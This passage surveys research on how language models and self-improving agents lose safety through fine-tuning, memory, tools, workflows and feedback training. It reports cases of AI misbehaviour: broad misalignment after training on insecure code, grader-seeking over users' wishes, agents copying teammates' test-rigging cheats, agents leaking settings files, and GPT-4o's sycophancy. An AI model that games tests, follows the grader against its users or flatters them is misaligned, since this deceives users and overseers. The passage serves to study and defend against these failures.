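The premise that safe weights make up a tiny share of the space may still be true, because volume shrinks very quickly with radius when there are so many dimensions. In two dimensions, a circle with half the radius of another has a quarter of its area. In *n* dimensions, the share is 1/2ⁿ. If safe weights reached half as far in every direction as the weights that training could explore, then with 7 billion weights their share of the space would be a decimal point followed by about two billion zeros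 before the first nonzero digit. A model can therefore have safe weights around it in almost every direction even if they fill only a tiny part of the space.

There is also more than one such region. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model that specialises in mathematics, works even though it is 1,821 units from Qwen2.5-7B, far outside the basin. Nobody has counted the good regions, so the small share is only a reasonable guess.

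The evidence does change where the danger comes from. An agent that wandered at random among the eleven numbered behaviours soon met disaster, but a language model whose weights changed at random would stay fairly safe for a long time. Language models become unsafe because training pushes all the weights together in a direction set by the examples, and some examples push towards unsafe behaviour. The argument therefore depends less on the size of the safe region than on the premise that the learning signal doesn't reliably keep the agent inside it.

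### Steering the updates

If direction is what matters, a developer can try to control it. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare an aligned model with the version its makers had before alignment. The difference between the two sets of weights gives an alignment direction. During fine-tuning, their method splits each change to the weights into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it, and adds a penalty for the second part:

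total loss = task loss + *λ* · (size of the part at right angles)²

If an update moves the weights 3 units along the alignment direction and 4 units at right angles to it, only the 4 units are penalised, and the penalty with *λ* = 1 is 16.

The main tests of AsFT used LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, trained to sort news articles by topic. Up to a fifth of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. On average, the model gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1% after AsFT. Its sorting accuracy was about the same, at 83.3% and 83.8%. When a fifth of the training examples were harmful, the rate of unsafe answers was 46.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 6.0% with AsFT.

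The method worked less well on the school mathematics task, where 14.4% of answers were still unsafe, down from 56%. It also reduced accuracy on the news task by 1.7 points for Gemma-2 and 2.4 points for Qwen-2. The method normally needs the weights from before alignment, which not every company publishes. A variant that instead uses harmful examples to find a direction to avoid reduced unsafe answers only from 14.8% to 9.0%.

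It is less clear why the penalty works. It may help mostly because it keeps the weights close to their starting point. Yang and colleagues treat the part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction as the source of harm, and they found that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights at 89.96° to that direction. But their random directions were at 89.51°, since almost every direction in a space this large is nearly at right angles to any given one. Peng and colleagues found that safety holds in random directions, which are also nearly at right angles to the alignment direction.

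### Leaving out the examples that pull hardest

Another way to control the direction is to choose the examples. The gradient of a training example shows how the weights would have to change to make its answer more probable, and the size of the gradient shows how strongly the example pulls on them. In April 2026, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, reported that examples with a strong pull do most of the damage. They sorted the 15,000 harmless examples in Dolly by the size of their gradients and trained models on different fifths of the collection:

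| Examples used | Attack success, Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success, LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Strongest pull | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random fifth | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Medium pull | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples that moved the model's outputs most toward those of the version before alignment were often ones that called for a very short answer, such as a single category, where the aligned model would have written a paragraph. Learning to be terse seemed to undo some of the safety training as well. The short answers are harmless in themselves, which may be why people who check a data set for harmful content can miss the examples that weaken refusals.

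The method therefore trains only on examples with a medium pull. Bach and colleagues tested it on models that learned four kinds of task in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, attacks on Qwen2.5 succeeded 10.2% of the time, compared with 36.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Attacks on LLaMA-3.1 succeeded 18.3% of the time, compared with 44.2%. When the training examples were selected at random, the rates were 31.1% for Qwen2.5 and 31.9% for LLaMA-3.1, so some of the benefit, especially for LLaMA, seems to come from using fewer examples.

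Limiting the size of each pull helped little, with attack success still at 31.2% on Qwen2.5. With the penalty on changing important weights, which researchers also use to stop reinforcement learners forgetting, attack success was 17.4% on Qwen2.5 but 40.2% on LLaMA-3.1. The penalty protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks, which may not be the ones that matter for refusals.

Selecting examples takes 51% more computation, because the program calculates a separate gradient for many examples that it then discards. It also doesn't restore the original level of safety. Training on the examples with the weakest pull lowers attack success further, to 8.4% on Qwen2.5, but the models then learn their new tasks slightly less well, by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Avoiding any loss of safety would require examples that teach the model nothing.

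### No separate place for safety

Methods that restrict the direction of updates would work best if safety had its own directions, separate from those needed for learning other things. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find them.

Like Yang and colleagues, they took the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment and found the directions that contributed most to it. They did the same for models trained specifically to refuse. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful examples. If the main alignment directions were specific to safety, training on harmful examples should change the weights along them differently than training on mathematics does. Both kinds of training changed the weights along these directions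 to the same extent, and no more than along random directions.

However, when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of an update that lay along these directions, it still affected the models. The part kept from mathematics training improved their mathematics more than an equally large part in random directions did, and the part kept from harmful training made them more harmful. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect, whatever the training is for.

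They next trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update along the main alignment directions. The models became less harmful, but also worse at mathematics. Removing random parts reduced harm about as quickly, with less loss of mathematical ability. They also compared updates from useful, harmful and safety training in pairs. The harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair, as would be expected if both kinds of training changed the same set of weights in opposite directions.

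This seems to conflict with the results of AsFT, which uses the alignment direction and loses little accuracy. The difference may be due to timing. Ponkshe and colleagues cut pieces out of a finished update, while AsFT applies its penalty throughout training, so the model can still learn another way to fit the examples. Sorting news articles is also easier than mathematics and may need smaller changes. The results of Ponkshe and colleagues do rule out the simplest approach, which is to mark off a flat section of the weight space as "safety" and train freely in the rest. They tested only flat sections, so safety could still be separable in some more complicated way.

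### Safe because it can't do anything

The drop in both harm and ability shows a weakness in how researchers measure safety. Someone who looked only at the harmfulness scores would conclude that removing the alignment directions worked, but a model that gave a blank answer to every question would also score as perfectly harmless. Gordon's checks on her rovers had the same weakness.

Several of the results above should be read with this in mind. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes over the training data didn't always make a model more harmful, and they suspected that an overtrained model had become worse at answering requests, including harmful ones. A search for refusal phrases can overcount either refusals or successful attacks. Peng and colleagues noticed that the unaligned version of LLaMA2 sometimes repeated the standing instructions it had received, which their program counted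 as refusals. At the far ends of their scale, the models wrote gibberish without any refusal phrase, which the program counted as successful attacks.

Safety scores therefore mean little without tests of the model's abilities, including general ones. Accuracy on the new task shows whether fine-tuning achieved its purpose, but a model can learn to sort news and still become worse at reasoning. Bach and colleagues also gave their models four tests of general reasoning and knowledge. The method usually changed scores on these by no more than one or two points, so weaker understanding alone is unlikely to explain why their models refused more.

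### Narrow training with broad effects

In the cases so far, further training made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour much more widely. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples contained no opinions or advice. When they then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, it sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should rule over people.

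On a selected set of such questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, so 20% isn't an estimate of how the model would behave in ordinary use. Models trained on secure code for the same requests remained aligned. Models trained on the same flawed code also remained aligned when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class, so the broad change seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

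This is a serious problem for Bryson's idea of confining learning to separate modules, because a language model isn't divided into such modules. Training it to write code also unintentionally changes whatever else uses the same weights.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of basins. They calculated the direction in which training on the flawed code moves the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, and did the same for the secure code. The model retained its general knowledge equally well in both directions, but its refusals of harmful requests broke down after a much smaller shift in the flawed-code direction than in the secure-code direction. A model moving in the flawed-code direction could leave the safety basin while staying in the basin for general ability, and so remain capable but become misaligned.

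That describes how the model changes, but it doesn't explain why training on flawed code should change it that way. It may also measure the wrong thing. Volunteering hostile opinions is a different fault from obeying a harmful request, and Betley and colleagues found that their models behaved differently from models whose refusals had been removed.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports patterns of activity inside the models that correspond to kinds of character. One, which the researchers called a toxic persona, became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, a model learns from its first training to imitate many kinds of writer, and the easiest way to fit examples of sneaky code is to become more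 like the kind of writer who would produce it. This explains the effect of the computer security class, because an honest teacher might write the same code. It also fits the researchers' finding that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to bring a misaligned model back, though somebody has to notice the change first.

### Learning to please the grader

In all these cases the training examples were faulty, or at least unsuitable. Reinforcement learning can cause a gradual change of a different kind. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model can get high scores by doing what its users want or by working out what the grader scores highly. As long as both lead to the same answers, the scores don't show which it is learning.

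In a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues tested copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning. They trained each copy to believe that its grader preferred one thing while its users or developers preferred another, then checked whose preference it followed. The later a copy came in the run, the more it followed the grader's preference.

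Unlike a model that forgets its safety training, this one seems to have learned the unwanted behaviour from the learning signal itself. More training of the same kind would probably strengthen that behaviour, as with the controller whose gain could only rise. While the grader rewards what users want, the model's behaviour stays acceptable, and a developer who checks only the scores will see steady improvement. However, the run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how strongly a released model would favour its grader over its users.

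## Agents and assistants that keep learning in use

The researchers who tested o3 could stop the training and inspect each saved copy. But some agents built on language models keep changing after release, and nobody chooses what they learn from. They train on tasks they have generated, keep notes on past jobs, write software tools for later use or rearrange the steps of their work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies how such changes affect safety and uses the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour.

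They describe an agent by four parts that can change: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the way it divides up a job and combines the results. One round of learning is

*θ*′ = *f*(*θ*, *τ*, *r*)

where *θ* stands for the four parts together, *τ* is the record of a task, *r* is the feedback on it, and *f* is the procedure that updates the agent. Designers choose *f* to make the agent perform better over many tasks, so the objective usually contains nothing about safety. The safe region is the set of policies that still refuse harmful requests and serve the user's real interests. A change to any of the four parts can take the agent out of it.

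### Model, memory, tools and workflow

For the model route, Shao and colleagues tested Absolute-Zero, in which one language model invents coding tasks and then solves them, while a program runs the code to check the answers. After this training, the share of safe answers that four Qwen2.5 models gave to 400 harmful requests fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. About a third of their answers had already been unsafe before the training. The two models that specialised in code had refused about 32% of requests for malicious code, but afterwards they refused only 0.6% and 5.0%. In a separate run of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. The invented tasks contained nothing openly harmful, so this looks like the weakening of safety that Qi and colleagues found after fine-tuning on everyday instructions.

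SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on its own recent failures, also became less safe. It carried out the unsafe action in 39.5% of tests before this training and 55.3% afterwards. On tests with phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

An agent can change just as much while its weights stay fixed. A coding agent worked through real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. When given these notes, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining answers, about a quarter, were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

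Each of the 25 tests of the tool route had two tasks. The first led the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second invited it to reuse the tool where careless use could do harm, for instance on an archive built to overwrite system files. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. There is no figure for agents that start the second task without a stored tool, so the tests don't show how much of the danger comes from reuse. In nearly half of the unsafe cases, the stored tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely.

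Agents also adopted other people's tools too readily. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Even the most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time. But the agents were instructed to read mainly the project's description and use the code only for reference, which makes the low refusal rate less surprising.

After 20 rounds of searching for a better way to organise coding work, a program called AFlow produced a workflow that writes three solutions and picks the best. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The picking step tends to pick the most detailed solution, so the workflow may refuse only when all three attempts are refusals. If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three will be refusals 4.8% of the time, which is close to the observed 5.6%.

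| Route | Measure | Before | After | After attempted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute-Zero, 7B base) | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory (coding agent) | Refusals of malicious-code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools (Qwen3-235B, outside code) | Refusals of infected projects | Not measured | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of malicious-code requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

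The fix for the model was a short round of extra safety training. The other fixes were sentences added to the agent's instructions, such as a reminder that memories are "for reference only". For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool before storing it and judging it again before reuse, but they did not test this. Where an agent's original level of safety is known, none of the tested fixes fully restored it.

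### A refund at round 60

Memory can also change an agent suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that stored its conversations with the customers' ratings and consulted them later. They ran it for 100 rounds and asked it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became unsafe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

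With only ten questions, one answer moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, so the exact shape of the curve means little. But the logs show that a single event caused the change, and a test at round 50 would have given no warning of it.

In a larger test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. They made 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without memories, but with them the unsafe rate averaged 71.8%. The reminder that memories are only for reference reduced it to 51.4%. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers built the histories to mislead, these figures measure how strongly misleading memories affect the models' behavior, but not how often ordinary use would produce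 such memories.

### Harmless memories and planted ones

Later work removed the misleading histories. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless web and household tasks. All seven then carried out harmful requests more often. On one set of web tests, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17% to 23%. When the researchers replaced the memories with other instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38%, so longer prompts don't explain the effect.

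The memories record how to complete tasks and contain no examples of refusing one. The replay buffer of a DQN that no longer encounters catastrophes has the same gap. However, in a minority of the cases that turned unsafe, the memories mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly, so it could complete a harmful task it had previously bungled. These cases, which made up as much as 39% of the total for Claude on household tasks, do not reflect a loss of caution.

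*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces how a bad request can lead an agent to do harm when it later receives a harmless one. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends local settings files, which may contain passwords, to a team server, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, in another session, a user asks only for the standard scripts. The agent looks up the saved procedure and sends the files to an outside address, although no one has asked for that.

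One study tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. Each agent worked through nine malicious and nine related harmless tasks, then did three harmless tasks in a new session, carrying over only its saved skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 looked one up in the new session, and 15 did harm there. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

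This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience made agents less safe, because Zhao's team tested the agents with harmful requests after they had gained experience, while Mao's team used harmless ones. Harmless experience seems to make an agent more likely to obey a harmful request without making it do harm unprompted.

### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Agents in a team can also find bad examples in one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish properly, so an agent that tailored its code to pass the faulty test was cheating. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents,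 counting each working session of a model as one agent, and about 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna.

When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents who later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

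The 94% comes from gpt-5.6-luna, and other models varied widely. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in the record, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated, far below 94% but far above 4%. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. This is probably because a rejected entry still contains working code for passing a test that no honest program can pass.

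Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 after two warnings. When the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

For a single agent, this is mostly not learning, which is a lasting change in policy. These agents had fixed weights, and the same policy was responding to a different situation that now included a teammate's cheat. The effect lasted for a while within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first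 problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

If the team and its shared record count as one agent, the team did learn to cheat, because the record lasts from round to round and changes what the team does, just as stored conversations changed what the customer service agent did. A bound then has to apply to the record as well as to the model.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

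Most deployed assistants learn from use more slowly. The company collects users' reactions, trains a new version on them and releases it to everyone. In April 2025 this process produced an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered and agreed with users far too much. On 29 April, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

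OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its second account, OpenAI also mentions changes to the use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

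A small change in weighting can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs give them 4 and 9. If the thumbs count for half as much as the primary signal, the honest answer wins by 10 to 9.5. If they count for 0.7 as much, the flattering answer wins by 11.3 to 10.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery from then on. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its own.)

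Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. The user trial was also poorly suited to finding sycophancy, because such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and a model trained to collect thumbs-up should do well on that measure.

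OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

Outside evidence supports the claim that the model flattered users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports public complaints about it, and *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, objects that the model called people brilliant and even divine. Only OpenAI's word supports the rest, including the new reward signal, the weakened safeguard, the test results and the experts' doubts. The claim about what caused the flattery has the weakest support, and OpenAI calls it an early assessment. Neither of OpenAI's accounts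 compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious way to check. The first account also says that OpenAI generally uses thumbs feedback to teach its models, but neither explains how the April signal differed.

OpenAI announced that behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even when the measured results look good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and would give more weight to expert testers. It made these commitments within days of the rollback, so they show what OpenAI thought had failed rather than whether the new process works.

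### Tests, rollback and limits on memory

Developers most often bound learning in use by testing each version before release. Gordon similarly rechecked a plan after each edit, but she proved that the plan obeyed a stated rule, while a test only samples behaviour. GPT-4o passed its tests because nobody had written one for the relevant problem. Tests can also miss a slow decline. If a company lets each version be at most one point less safe than the last, 20 versions can all pass and still lose 20 points in total, much as PPO limits each update but not their sum. Comparing every version with the same early one avoids this.

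Robots that test updates in a simulation of their own bodies may have a further difficulty. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that such a test is only as reliable as its model of the body, which can become out of date.

Rollback limits how long a bad version stays in use. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change an agent makes to itself, marking versions known to be safe, and testing in advance that the operator can restore them. The customer service agent's operator could restore its memory from round 50. That would remove the bad lesson and anything useful from the next ten rounds, but it would not reverse the refunds already paid. Rollback also has to delete the bad entry. With Vaid's audit note, the cheat stayed in the record and most agents still copied it.

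The third bound restricts what may enter memory. Storing refusals alongside successes kept Zhao's agents from becoming much less safe, but also led them to complete fewer harmless tasks. Vaid suggests that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

Mao and colleagues built a more elaborate filter, SafeEvolve. When the agent proposes a new skill, one program scores its risk and marks the unsafe steps, and a second may delete or narrow those steps but never add text. When a later task looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk, and it retires skills that have led to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a set of harmless tasks. They compared both with other safeguards on an agent called OpenClaw, averaging over two learning methods:

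| OpenClaw in a new session | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks with harm |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 24.0% | 1.3% |
| Learning without safeguards | 53.3% | 21.3% |
| Same controls, judging usefulness only | 72.0% | 8.0% |
| SecureClaw (rule-based audit) | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| SafeEvolve | 40.7% | 4.0% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 52.0% | 5.3% |

The completion figure for no learning comes from a second AI judge. Each learning row covers 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve's lead over SecureClaw in preventing harm is only one task (six harmful tasks against seven). The figures show that safeguards help a great deal, but not which one is safest. Even controls that checked only for usefulness removed more than half of the harm. SafeEvolve did reduce the share of tasks in which the agent looked up an unsafe skill to 8.7%, compared with 24.7% for SecureClaw, and that difference might matter over a longer period of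 use.

### Filing changes in advance

Medical regulators face the same problem with software that improves after approval. Makers would rarely update their software if every update needed a new application, but if no update needed one, the product would soon differ from the one approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers the predetermined change control plan as a compromise. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current guidance to 18 August 2025, and King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) dates an earlier final version to December 2024.

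FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says a plan should describe the changes the maker intends, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then introduce the changes the plan covers without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that other changes may still need a new application.

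For example, a maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals, and to release a version only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. A version that looked for tumours would fall outside the plan. The safe region is then a set of permitted versions that people define before learning begins, as Gordon did with her list of safe edits. This approach suits changes that a maker can foresee, so it works much less well for an agent that writes its own tools, which nobody can describe in advance. FDA (2026) has since asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

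### What a system loses if it cannot learn

The simplest bound is to switch off learning in deployed systems, and the OpenClaw figures give some idea of what would be lost. Without learning, the agent completed 24% of the harmless tasks in the new session. With learning and no safeguards, it completed 53%, but harm rose by 20 points. Learning is then worthwhile only if a harmful act is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a completed task is good. With SecureClaw, completed tasks rose by 36 points and harm by about 3, which raises the threshold to about 11, although this estimate depends on a handful of harmful tasks.

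Leaking a company's passwords surely does more harm than completing 11 more routine jobs does good, so on these figures a cautious company would keep the agent from learning. But half of the tasks the agent learned from were malicious, a much higher share than in most ordinary use. Across the 21 combinations, agents that learned only from harmless tasks completed about as many tasks in the new session and did harm in 1.5% of them. The balance of benefit and harm is therefore much better when the operator can control who supplies the experience. Even on harmless tasks, though, learning improved performance during the learning period in only 15 of the 21 combinations.

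There are no such figures for GPT-4o. Restoring the previous version removed the flattery, but it also removed any improvements the update had made through fresher data and better use of memory, and OpenAI doesn't say how large those were. The company had released five major updates to the model in about a year. On that schedule, a few extra weeks of testing would delay improvements, but users would still get them. A ban on learning from use would sacrifice far more, because it would also rule out learning from thumbs-down signals, which OpenAI says usually mean something went wrong.
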